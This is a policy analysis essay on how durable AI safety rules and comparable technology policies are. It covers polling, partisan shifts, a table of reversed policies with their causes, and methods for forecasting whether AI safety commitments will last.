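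The wording of some questions also encourages people to say they are worried. In September Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that AI could threaten human survival, and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned. Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. That is probably fair, but a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something they consider very unlikely.

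### The parties change places

The national average has stayed steady, but the parties' levels of concern have shifted a lot relative to each other. Republicans used to be more worried than Democrats. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) traces how Democrats caught up, and Roser gives the 2026 figures.

| More concerned than excited | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
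|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Republicans used to be 13 points more likely than Democrats to be worried about AI, but Democrats are now seven points more likely to be. (Both groups include independents who lean towards the party.) AP-NORC found a wider gap on whether AI is developing too fast, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying it is. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

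Some of the change in public confidence depends on which party is in office. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. These opposite shifts can't both reflect a change in the government's technical ability to regulate. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that confidence in federal regulation slipped from 39% to 36% over three years in Fox News polls, and that small change may likewise hide larger, opposite shifts among Republicans and Democrats.

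Republicans became less worried about AI between August 2023 and June 2025. In that period the party promised to repeal Biden's order, won the election and repealed it. The politicians may have been responding to voters, or voters to the politicians, and polls taken two years apart cannot show which. About half of Republicans were still more concerned than excited about AI five months after the repeal, so the repeal did not reflect a general belief among them that AI was safe.

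Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on at least one question about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked in early 2026, and again that summer, whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share who thought so rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans.

### The public as thermostat

Christopher Wlezien, whose work Baumgartner and Jones cite, set out the thermostat idea in 1995. People compare the policy they want, P*, with the policy they have, P, and their demand for more is the difference:

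R = P* − P

Public demand for more regulation can fall when policy changes, even if nobody changes their mind about the right level. Suppose people want regulation at 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the government provides 40. Demand for more is the difference, 20. If new laws raise regulation to 70, demand becomes −10 and people ask for less. Wlezien tested this idea on American government spending and found it worked especially well for defence. In 1980 more than half of Americans thought the country spent too little on its military. By 1985, after several years of rapid increases, fewer than one in five did.

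Falling support for "more regulation" after a new rule therefore doesn't show that people have stopped fearing the technology, because they may have got what they wanted. Questions about worry are closer to measuring P*, and questions about whether the government has done too little measure R.

In the AI series, the thermostatic model implies that demand for regulation should have risen after Trump revoked Biden's order. Quinnipiac's figure did rise, from 69% to 74%, but the increase is barely larger than sampling error. The first poll also came three months after the revocation, so it may have missed the main response. Growing worry about jobs would also have increased demand by raising P*, the public's preferred level of regulation.

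The June 2026 order is a cleaner test because Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people before and after it. If the public had noticed the government doing more, the share saying it was doing "too little" should have fallen. Instead, it rose by 2.5 points (confidence interval: −2.1 to +7.2), so a large thermostatic response is very unlikely. The survey could detect changes in opinion, since opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12 points over the same months.

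This is weak evidence against Wlezien's thermostatic model, in which public opinion responds to changes in policy. The June order required nothing of any company, and most people had probably never heard of it. A fair test would need a federal law that received wide news coverage.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers show no shift toward seeing AI as safer that a government could reasonably have followed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% each time. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority rose from about half in 2016 to about 70% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

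The 2023 survey took place in October, the month Biden signed his order, so these surveys show no decline in expert concern before the policy began, but they can't show what researchers thought when Trump revoked it. Most people invited did not reply. Wording affected the answers here too. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10%.

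Experts can also be far more optimistic than the public on other subjects. The Next Web (2026) reports Pew figures showing that 73% of AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. Pew's experts were a different group, but one person could easily expect AI to be good for work and still see a small chance of catastrophe.

### Modified food and cryptocurrency

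The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, recorded growing opposition to genetically modified food between 1996 and 1999, when European governments stopped approving new modified crops. Opposition did not soften before approvals resumed in 2004, or soon afterwards. In 2005, 27% of Europeans agreed that modified food should be encouraged. By 2010 only 23% did, and 61% were against.

The apparent fall in Europeans' worry about genetically modified food between 2010 and 2019 may reflect a change in survey format. In the 2010 survey, people rated each risk separately, and 66% said they were worried about modified organisms in food. In the 2019 survey, people picked up to five concerns from a list, and 27% picked modified ingredients. Someone who worried about modified food, but worried more about pesticides, hormones, additives, pollution and food poisoning, would count as worried in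 the first survey but not in the second.

The 2010 Eurobarometer provides better evidence about the EU's 2025 deal on gene-edited plants. It described two ways of making a disease-resistant apple. When the added gene came from another species, 33% of people wanted the technique encouraged, and when it came from another apple, 55% did. The deal makes a similar distinction. Many Europeans seem to have accepted that distinction 13 years before the Commission proposed it, so a change in belief can hardly explain why the Commission acted when it did.

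The US loosened its cryptocurrency policy while most of the public still distrusted cryptocurrency. In a Pew poll in March 2023, four months after FTX collapsed, three quarters of adults who had heard of cryptocurrency were not confident that the ways of investing in it and using it were reliable and safe. They made up about 66% of all adults, and the figure was 63% in February 2024. Within sixteen months of that second poll, the SEC had dropped its main cryptocurrency lawsuits and its accounting bulletin. Confidence might have jumped during the 2024 campaign, after the second poll, but several members of Congress had turned against the bulletin before then.

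### Why worry may not protect a rule

A rule can have majority support and still be easy to repeal. Imagine 1,000 voters, of whom 700 want to keep a safety rule and 300 want it gone. If 1% of its supporters and 5% of its opponents would change their vote over it, a politician who repeals the rule loses seven votes and gains fifteen. The political penalty for repeal, R in the earlier inequality, depends on the seven supporters who would change their vote, not on all 700.

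AI appears to be an issue that many people call important but that gives neither party much advantage. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority. But a similar share said the same about protecting workers, and respondents could rate as many things important as they liked. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Yet only 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, compared with 21% who trusted the Republicans more and 39% who trusted neither.

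In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, voters slightly preferred Republicans to Democrats on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, called this the Republicans' only bright spot in the poll. Despite this lead, they lost both chambers of Congress seven weeks later.

More public attention would not necessarily help AI rules last, since Freitas-Groff found that policies with more prior news coverage persisted slightly less well. It also matters which part of AI people pay attention to. In a Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed a data centre in their own community by 65% to 24%, and 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason. Politicians can respond to that opposition by blocking building permits, without defending any rules on how companies test their models.

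## Comparing the cases: how fast they reversed and what drove them

Elections, courts, competition, rivals' advances and accidents explain most of the reversals in these histories, while changes in public fear explain few. The table lists thirteen policies that governments or companies reversed and four that still stand. The last column gives the cause that best fits the evidence, though most cases had more than one cause.

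| Policy | Instrument | Start | End | Time | Direction | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order | Presidential order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | Looser | Election |
| Colorado's AI Act | Statute | May 2024 | May 2026 | 24 months | Looser | Industry objections |
| Chlorpyrifos ban | Agency rule | August 2021 | November 2023 | 26 months | Looser | Court |
| First asbestos ban | Agency rule | July 1989 | October 1991 | 27 months | Looser | Court |
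| Anthropic's pause promise | Pledge | September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 months | Looser | Competition |
| SEC's crypto accounting bulletin | Guidance | March 2022 | January 2025 | 34 months | Looser | Election |
| Biden's crypto order | Presidential order | March 2022 | January 2025 | 35 months | Looser | Election |
| 2017 additions to the chemical accident rule | Agency rule | January 2017 | December 2019 | 35 months | Looser | Election |
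| Pause on risky pathogen research | Funding condition | October 2014 | December 2017 | 38 months | Looser | End of a policy review |
| El Salvador's bitcoin law | Statute | June 2021 | January 2025 | 44 months | More cautious | IMF loan |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines | Funding condition | June 1976 | April 1982 | 70 months | Looser | Evidence and competition |
| Google's list of banned AI uses | Pledge | June 2018 | February 2025 | 80 months | Looser | Competition |
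| Bush's stem-cell limit | Presidential order | August 2001 | March 2009 | 91 months | Looser | Election |
| EU AI Act | Statute | June 2024 | In force | 30 months so far | Some duties delayed | Late standards and competitiveness |
| NIST's AI risk framework | Guidance | January 2023 | In effect | 46 months so far | Unchanged | Voluntary, so cheap to keep |
| Core chemical accident programme | Agency rule | June 1996 | In force | 30 years so far | Unchanged | Both parties accept it |
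| Montreal Protocol | Treaty | September 1987 | In force | 39 years so far | Stricter | Substitutes and trade measures |

The median life of the thirteen reversed policies is 35 months, and ten of them ended within 48 months, the length of a presidential term. By instrument, the medians are:

| Instrument | Reversed policies | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | 3 | 27 months |
| Statute | 2 | 34 months |
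| Presidential order | 3 | 35 months |
| Guidance or funding condition | 3 | 38 months |
| Voluntary pledge | 2 | 55 months |

This is nearly the reverse of the legal ranking, in which statutes are hardest to undo and pledges easiest. The medians do not show that pledges are sturdier than rules, because they leave out every policy that survived, each group has only two or three members, and the sample was not drawn at random. Legal form mostly affects whether a policy ends at all. Among policies that did end, the timing often depended on something else, such as how long a lawsuit took.

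The direction column also needs to be read with care. Twelve of the thirteen reversals loosened a policy, but those twelve policies were all restrictions, which can only reverse by becoming looser. Governments usually tighten policy by writing a new rule or amending an old one, so most tightening doesn't appear in a list of reversals.

### Elections

Four of the thirteen reversals came within 100 days of the White House changing parties. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office. Three days later he revoked Biden's crypto order, and the SEC withdrew its bulletin the same day. Obama lifted the stem-cell limit on his 48th day. The White House has changed parties eight times since June 1976, so these 100-day windows cover about 4% of the period. If the nine federal reversals in the table had come at random times, an average of 0.4 would have fallen within the eight windows combined.

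A 100-day test misses slower cases. The 2016 election almost certainly doomed the additions to the chemical accident rule, but EPA needed nearly three years to remove them. It can also include coincidences. El Salvador amended its bitcoin law nine days after Trump took office, but it did so because of a loan agreement from the month before. Google deleted its list of banned AI uses six days later. Its executives cited global competition, but the new administration's dislike of AI restrictions may have made the deletion easier.

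Some policies survive a change of party even when the new president could revoke them with a signature. A new president has little reason to revoke an order that requires little of anyone. Biden's White House kept Trump's earlier AI orders in place, according to Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025), which also cites Stanford research that found agencies had carried out those orders unevenly.

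Some parts of a policy can also survive while others are reversed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) traces federal rules on the government's own use of AI. Agencies have had to list their AI systems since December 2020, and that duty has survived two changes of party. A 2024 memorandum added duties to tell people when agencies used AI on them and to let them opt out. The Trump administration dropped both in April 2025 but kept Biden's requirements for appeals and human oversight.

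Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, blames Biden's decision to use an executive order. In the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he argues that the order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan work on a law. Using an order certainly made a one-day reversal possible. It is much less clear that Congress would otherwise have passed a law, since it has not passed a general AI safety law under Biden or Trump.

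### Competitiveness

Industry can complain about lost competitiveness at any time, so the complaint explains a reversal only if something made it more pressing beforehand. In Europe, soaring gas prices made it more pressing before the Commission shelved its stricter chemicals law, and Draghi's report did so 14 months before the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

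The sequence was much quicker in Washington in 2026. Trump pulled the May version of his order on advanced models amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). Mitchell adds in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) that David Sacks and other technology leaders had reportedly called Trump.

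The recombinant DNA guidelines fit the pattern less well. Genentech announced its bacterial insulin in September 1978, three months before NIH loosened the guidelines, but NIH had published the proposed changes in July. The announcement may have made the final decision easier, but it cannot have prompted the proposal, although companies and researchers were already complaining about the guidelines before July.

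In the European and Washington cases, the economic argument stopped or delayed requirements that had not yet taken effect, but nearly all existing duties stayed in place.

### DeepSeek and Biden's AI order

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it described as performing "on par with OpenAI-o1", then one of the best American models (DeepSeek (2025)). The shared date does not establish a link between the two events. Financier Worldwide's *AI's next era* (2025), an article by three lawyers, attributes the revocation to worries about Chinese competition and credits R1 with spurring governments around the world to act.

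| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order |
| 8 July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order, and DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Order 14179 on AI dominance |
| 24–27 January 2025 | Technology shares fall |
| 27 January 2025 | Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI action plan |

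Trump first made the promise at a rally in Iowa about five weeks after Biden signed the order. He said he would cancel it "on day one" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. His stated reason was free speech, and R1 was not released until more than a year later.

R1 also drew little attention at first because the inauguration overshadowed it, according to Pigman (2025), in *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts sector*. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, dates the market reaction to 24–27 January, when Nvidia lost 17% of its value. Investors were reacting mainly to cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. It put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6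 million, whereas outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. (Later analyses questioned DeepSeek's figure.)

Trump had revoked the old order and signed the new one before shares fell. The administration itself appeared "blindsided" (Meyer, 2025). The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which the three lawyers present as a possible response to R1, cannot have been one either, because its backers announced it the day after R1 came out and could not have organised a project of that size so quickly.

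DeepSeek could have influenced only what came later. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that lawmakers and companies were calling for tighter controls on chip exports, tariffs on imported chips and clearer federal AI standards. It was unsure whether the administration would stay hands-off or become more involved. The R Street Institute also testified to Congress that the answer was more freedom to innovate.

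The revocation would have happened without DeepSeek, because the administration had already chosen its direction. On 24 January, before Trump had commented on DeepSeek, Fortune (2025) quoted an advocate for AI safeguards saying that Trump's "top priority on AI is out-innovating the rest of the world". DeepSeek probably made it harder to argue for restoring Biden's reporting duty, and it may have increased the action plan's focus on China.

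#### A second Chinese breakthrough

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which ranked third on one widely used index. Taboga finds that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% around the release, the same as around R1's, though other news was moving markets both times. Kimi K3 is a better test than R1 of whether a rival's advance loosens safety rules, because this time the White House already had an oversight policy it could have dropped.

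Advocates drew opposite conclusions from Kimi K3. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue against requiring such approval (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Meanwhile, Tom's Hardware reported that officials had revived plans to restrict Chinese models, including a draft order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving any they host.

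Trump left the June order in place, and ten weeks after Kimi K3 appeared he and six companies signed their safety accord. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts less caution as a leader's advantage shrinks, so these events are some evidence against applying it directly to governments. That evidence is limited because the accord was voluntary and Trump still thought America was far ahead.

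Loosening rules to win a race may also be a mistake. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that good rules support technological leadership, citing the history of nuclear power and biotechnology. Even if that is right, governments may still loosen their rules, because they act on how much they believe a rule holds them back.

### When a rival's advance brings more state action

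American policy on biotechnology has been a mixed response to competition from China. Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in a 2022 defence law. In April 2025, after consulting more than 1,800 people and organisations, the commission warned that the United States might never catch up with China unless it acted within three years. The commission's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) reports that American researchers' share of the most-cited synthetic biology papers fell from 45% in 2010 to 7% in 2023, while China's rose from 13% to 60%.

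The commission did want lighter regulation, and asked Congress to create simple routes to market and exempt familiar products from unnecessary rules. But it also asked for at least $15 billion over five years, a coordination office in the White House, limits on the use of certain Chinese suppliers, and more work on safe and secure research. One of its principles was to cooperate on safety standards with other countries, "including China where prudent".

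According to BioCentury, the commission finished its report in 2024, before the new administration took office, so the administration did not influence its warning. Despite the warning, Trump tightened the rules less than a month after the report came out, ordering agencies to suspend dangerous pathogen research. Fear of China and fear of laboratory accidents applied to different parts of biotechnology, so the government could loosen one set of rules and tighten another.

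After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, the United States responded almost entirely by expanding government. President Eisenhower set up a committee of science advisers that November, and in February 1958 it recommended a civilian space agency (NASA). Eisenhower was unenthusiastic at first, but he signed the law creating NASA on 29 July, 298 days after Sputnik's launch, and the agency opened in October. Congress also overcame what the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* describes as decades of "strong resistance to federal aid to education". Funding for the National Science Foundation tripled, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*.

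The same Republican president and Democratic Congress were in office before and after, so no election explains this. Leaders thought the country lacked money and organisation, so they supplied both. Launching a satellite didn't require weakening a safety rule. A rival's breakthrough makes governments act against whatever they believe is holding them back, and it threatens a safety rule only when enough powerful people believe the rule is the obstacle.

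DeepSeek's R1 model gave less reason for urgency than Sputnik had. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", but CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* disagreed, arguing that Chinese models still depended on American-made hardware and that the AI race consists of many small advances.

### Accidents and new capabilities

Accidents and alarming new abilities usually came before tighter policy. Laboratory accidents led to the 2014 research pause, the explosion in West, Texas, to the 2017 chemical rule, and Claude Mythos Preview to the June 2026 order. Two governments with very different views of regulation wanted to examine Mythos. The day before Trump signed the order, the European Commission confirmed that it too had an agreement to get access to the model, according to PPC Land (2026).

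Such events raise the expected harm, H, and change who gets the blame. Officials can excuse ignoring a forecast by saying that forecasts are often wrong, but they will have trouble explaining a second explosion if they ignored the first. Nothing comparable pushes the other way, because years without accidents don't make the news.

An accident doesn't guarantee a lasting rule, however. The Trump administration began to undo American crypto restrictions 26 months after FTX collapsed.

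The fastest reversal followed a security alarm. On 12 June 2026 the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (DW). Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone else. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, after the company had added safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)). If the safeguards were the real reason, the government lifted the controls because the controls had worked. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the two sides negotiated in private.

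### One election, four fields

The 2024 American election changed policy in all four fields. Trump reversed AI and crypto policy in his first week. EPA announced on day 51 that it would reconsider the chemical accident rule, and Trump ordered a new pathogen policy on day 105. In neighbouring paragraphs of its platform, the Republican Party (2024) had promised to repeal the AI order and end the crypto "crackdown". It had also promised to slash regulations in general. Clifford Chance's *President Trump's first 7 days in office* (2025) notes that a single document revoked the AI order and several others that affected technology.

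These cases therefore aren't four separate confirmations that elections drive reversals. In all of them, a president had the power and the desire to replace his predecessor's policies. The changes weren't all deregulatory, because the new pathogen policy was stricter.

Three of the thirteen reversals in the table happened in that one week of January 2025. Without them, the median life rises only from 35 months to 36.5, so the short lives do not depend on the 2024 election. The evidence about elections does depend heavily on it, because without those three, reversals within 100 days of a change of party drop from four out of thirteen to one out of ten (the stem-cell limit).

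### Why most laws last and these policies did not

Major federal laws appear to have around a 1% chance or less of being reversed each year, while the reversed policies in the table typically lasted three years. Selection explains much of the difference, because the three-year figure covers only policies that were reversed. Suppose governments adopt 100 policies at once, each with a 5% chance of reversal every year. After five years, they will have reversed about 23, which will have lasted 2.4 years on average, even though the whole group has a half-life of 13.5 years. Those 23 would be about as short-lived as the policies in the AI and crypto cases, even though the technology had not made any policy more likely to be reversed.

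Selection works differently for the older cases. Asbestos and stem cells appear in the table because they are well-known disputes. Both have had decades in which a slower reversal could have appeared, so a short observation period did not limit how long their consensuses could be seen to last.

Legal form explains much of the remaining difference in how long policies lasted. The studies that find policies lasting longest cover statutes and referendums, but only two of the thirteen reversed policies were statutes. Presidents have also left most executive orders in place, but Trump revoked nearly two thirds of Biden's in a year. The AI order's early revocation was therefore ordinary for a disputed order under a hostile successor.

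A policy's age also matters. Congress is most likely to repeal a major law in the law's first ten years, and no AI policy in the table except Google's list has lasted four years. Many laws in the large samples are long past their riskiest years. The chemical accident programme shows the same difference within a single rule. Both parties have kept the core from 1996 but fought over additions that were seldom more than four years old.

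Of these factors, public attention probably explains the least. Every major model release puts AI back in the news, but Freitas-Groff found that news coverage had only a modest effect on whether policies persisted. Attention also led to the shift toward stricter policy in 2026.

The large samples probably overstate how long policies keep working, because a policy can stay on the books without being carried out. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. The missing evidence does not prove that agencies ignored the rest, but a count of formal repeals would not distinguish requirements that agencies implemented from any they ignored.

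Colorado's AI Act shows how much an estimated reversal rate depends on the number of laws counted. The act is the best-known state AI law that legislators have reversed, and it lasted two years. Gaikwad and colleagues report 131 state AI laws in 2024. If Colorado's were the only one repealed over the following two years, the hazard would be about 0.4% a year, within the range for major federal laws. Any lesser-known repeals would raise that figure, and many of the 131 were narrow laws that nobody had much reason to fight.

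## Forecasting whether an AI safety commitment will last

Forecasters predicted the end of Biden's AI order, but few expected Trump to return to oversight sixteen months later. They have done well when a politician announced a formal repeal and needed nobody's consent to carry it out. They have done worse with partial cuts, policies that officials stop carrying out, and changes of direction between elections. A useful method has to deal with those cases too.

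### Two laws that Ragusa expected to survive

After the 2024 election, Ragusa gave two 2022 laws a good chance of surviving the Congress of 2025 and 2026: the CHIPS Act, with its subsidies for chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, with its clean-energy credits. Ragusa reasoned that companies stood to lose billions of dollars, that Republicans disagreed among themselves about subsidies, and that many Republicans represented districts receiving the money.

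With a month of that Congress left, the CHIPS forecast looks right. Trump called the law a "horrible, horrible thing" in an address to Congress and asked the Speaker to repeal it, but Axios' *Republicans show little appetite to repeal CHIPS Act* (2025) found little support for repeal in the party. John Cornyn of Texas, one of the 17 Senate Republicans who had voted for the law, told The Texas Tribune (2025) that repeal was unlikely. Ragusa had written that virtually all Republicans opposed both laws, which was wrong about CHIPS and made its survival look more surprising than it was.

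However, the Commerce Department has in practice reversed much of the law's research programme, though the law remains in force. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) counts 49 subsidised projects at 24 companies, nine of them added since July 2025. But Commerce cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided, and had no detailed plan for rebuilding the research centre that the law requires. Ragusa had warned that presidents can undo laws without repealing them, but a forecast of repeal doesn't estimate how likely that is.

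The Inflation Reduction Act did worse, with Congress cutting its energy credits in July 2025, less than three years after Biden signed it. Muresianu's *How the One Big Beautiful Bill Changes Green Energy Tax Credits* puts the cut at $484.5 billion over ten years, about half the credits' expected cost. Buyers of electric cars lost their credits that September. To qualify for credits, new wind and solar plants had to start construction within a year or be running by the end of 2027. But the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) projects no savings from the credit for nuclear plants and higher spending on the one for carbon capture.

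Ragusa gave no probabilities, and a prediction that laws will continue "in some form" is hard to get wrong. A fair score is one correct prediction and one that was half right.

The three reasons applied to both laws, so they can't explain why one fared much better. Two other differences might explain it. The Inflation Reduction Act had passed without a single Republican vote, and its credits were so expensive that cutting them helped pay for the tax cuts in the same bill. A rule on testing AI models costs the Treasury little, so it would be less likely to be repealed to save money.

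### The IMD forecast

Three days before Trump took office, Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2025) predicted loose AI rules at home and strict protection of American technology from rivals (*Tough on the outside, soft on the inside*, an article for the business school IMD).

| Prediction | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety oversight winds down | True in 2025, partly undone in 2026 | Half right |
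| Limits on China's access to American AI technology stay or tighten | Tightened, loosened twice, then tightened again | Half right |
| States fill the gap | California and New York passed laws on the most powerful models | Right |
| Pressure grows for a single federal standard | It did, but Congress has not passed one | Right |
| Executive action may matter less than states, business and geopolitics | Orders, directives and an accord made most federal policy | Wrong so far |

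The score for the prediction on China depends on the date. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the existing export limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It then let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in return for a 25% tariff. Someone scoring the prediction in the summer of 2026 would therefore have marked it wrong. On 16 November 2026, however, the administration restricted exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under arms embargoes, including China, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The next day Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*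 (2026).

Evenett and colleagues did not foresee that a new model would change minds in the White House. Professional forecasters and policy specialists came closer at a 2023 workshop convened by Metaculus, a forecasting website. They saw little chance of meaningful American action on AI before 2027 but thought an AI incident would raise that chance, so readers knew what to watch for.

### Scores from forecasting platforms

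Platforms that ask many people for probabilities are easier to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The 31 forecasters in Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) gave an 89% chance that a president would revoke or materially amend Biden's order before November 2028. This was easy to predict after the 2024 election. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Bidens AI safety order* quotes policy analyst Samuel Hammond's 8 November prediction of a "day one repeal". The 92 forecasters in RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (2023) gave a 99% chance that the Act would regulate general-purpose models.

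The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked two questions about American policy in 2025. Its crowd's final forecasts gave a 1% chance of a binding AI statute and a 5% chance of broad new export controls on chips, cloud computing or model weights (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*). Neither happened, but these were the last forecasts before each question closed, when little time remained. One participant's page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, implies that the crowd had put the chance of the export controls at 55% in early May.

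| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order revoked or materially amended | 89% | Yes | 0.01 |
| EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models | 99% | Yes | 0.00 |
| Binding federal AI statute in 2025 | 1% | No | 0.00 |
| Broad new export controls in 2025, last forecast | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| The same question in early May 2025 | 55% | No | 0.30 |
| Trump keeps the core of Biden's January 2025 export rule until August 2025 | 66% | No | 0.44 |

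The last row comes from Manifold's *Will Trump broadly maintain the January 2025 AI diffusion export controls*, a play-money market with six traders, so it is weak evidence about forecasters in general. The Commerce Department began to rescind that rule in May 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Forecasters also had trouble predicting the policy shift of 2026. In August 2025, the Metaculus crowd gave a 35% chance that the government would mandate safety checks on AI models before January 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). That November, the estimate was 25%. Six months later, the White House was considering requiring approval for new models.

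News that officials are studying a rule should move a forecast less than a published text does, but some forecasters overreacted to such news. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers binding requirements adopted in 2026. An automated trader put the chance at 12% in the spring, then raised it to 45% when the White House said it was studying a vetting system. The June order was voluntary, like the May draft, as Tech Policy Press notes. No binding order or statute of the kind the question covers had followed by 5 December.

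### Writing a question that someone can settle

A forecast needs a date and a test that two people who disagree about the policy would apply in the same way. "Will the AI Safety Institute survive?" has neither. On Manifold's *If Trump is elected, will the shutdown of the US AI Safety*, traders bet on whether anyone would announce the institute's shutdown in 2025. After Commerce renamed the institute, a moderator settled the question as no, reasoning that it was the same organisation. One trader objected that an institute no longer about safety fit the spirit of a yes. Both had a point, because the wording could refer to either the organisation or its work.

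A better model is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*. To count, a bill had to become law, mention AI explicitly and create binding requirements. Executive orders, research funding and bills that only defined AI did not count.

A usable question about the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 would be "On 31 December 2029, will every company that signed have had an outside auditor report on its safety controls within the previous twelve months?" Whoever writes the question should also specify who judges the answer, on what evidence, and how to treat a company that merges or stops building models. If a law requires the same audits, the commitment should count as having survived, because its main requirement would still be in place.

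The chance that every company keeps a commitment depends heavily on how many companies signed it. If each of six companies has a 5% chance of dropping out each year, and they decide independently, the chance that all six remain after three years is 0.95^18, or about 40%. If they all stay or leave together, the chance is 0.95^3, or about 86%. Companies watch their rivals, so the real chance is probably between these figures. The chance that most signatories remain would be different from the chance that all of them do.

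### Setting the hazards

A forecast should start from the reversal rate for policies with the same legal form. Presidents revoke about 11% of executive orders in an average term, or roughly 3% a year, while the risk of reversal for major statutes is around 1% a year or less. Nobody has measured a rate for voluntary pledges, so a forecaster has to guess one and should say it is a guess.

The next adjustment is for changes of party. In the American cases, the risk of reversal comes almost immediately after one. Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and other actions on his first day, according to Quarles' *2023 AI Safety Executive Order Revoked and What Lies Ahead for AI*. A forecast therefore needs a separate, higher hazard rate for the year in which a new president takes office.

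How much higher the hazard is when a new president takes office depends on what that president would want. A Democrat who takes office in 2029 might replace a Republican order on AI testing with a stricter one, which would end the order but continue the testing. A high hazard at that handover would therefore be a mistake in a forecast of whether testing will last.

A forecaster should consider shocks last. The average reversal rate for a class of policies already reflects the usual number of shocks, so the forecaster should raise it only if the policy is more exposed to them than others in its class.

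### A worked example

Take an order in force at the start of 2027 that the other party dislikes. All the inputs here are illustrative. In an ordinary year it has a 5% chance of reversal. In 2029 that rises to 50% if the other party takes office, which has even odds. The hazard for 2029 is the average of the two cases:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 5% = 27.5%

The chance that the order is still in force at the end of 2029 is then

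0.95 × 0.95 × 0.725 = 65%

This average combines an 86% chance if the president's party keeps the White House with a 45% chance if it loses. The forecast should move most of the way towards one of those figures on election night in November 2028, before anyone has changed or revoked the order.

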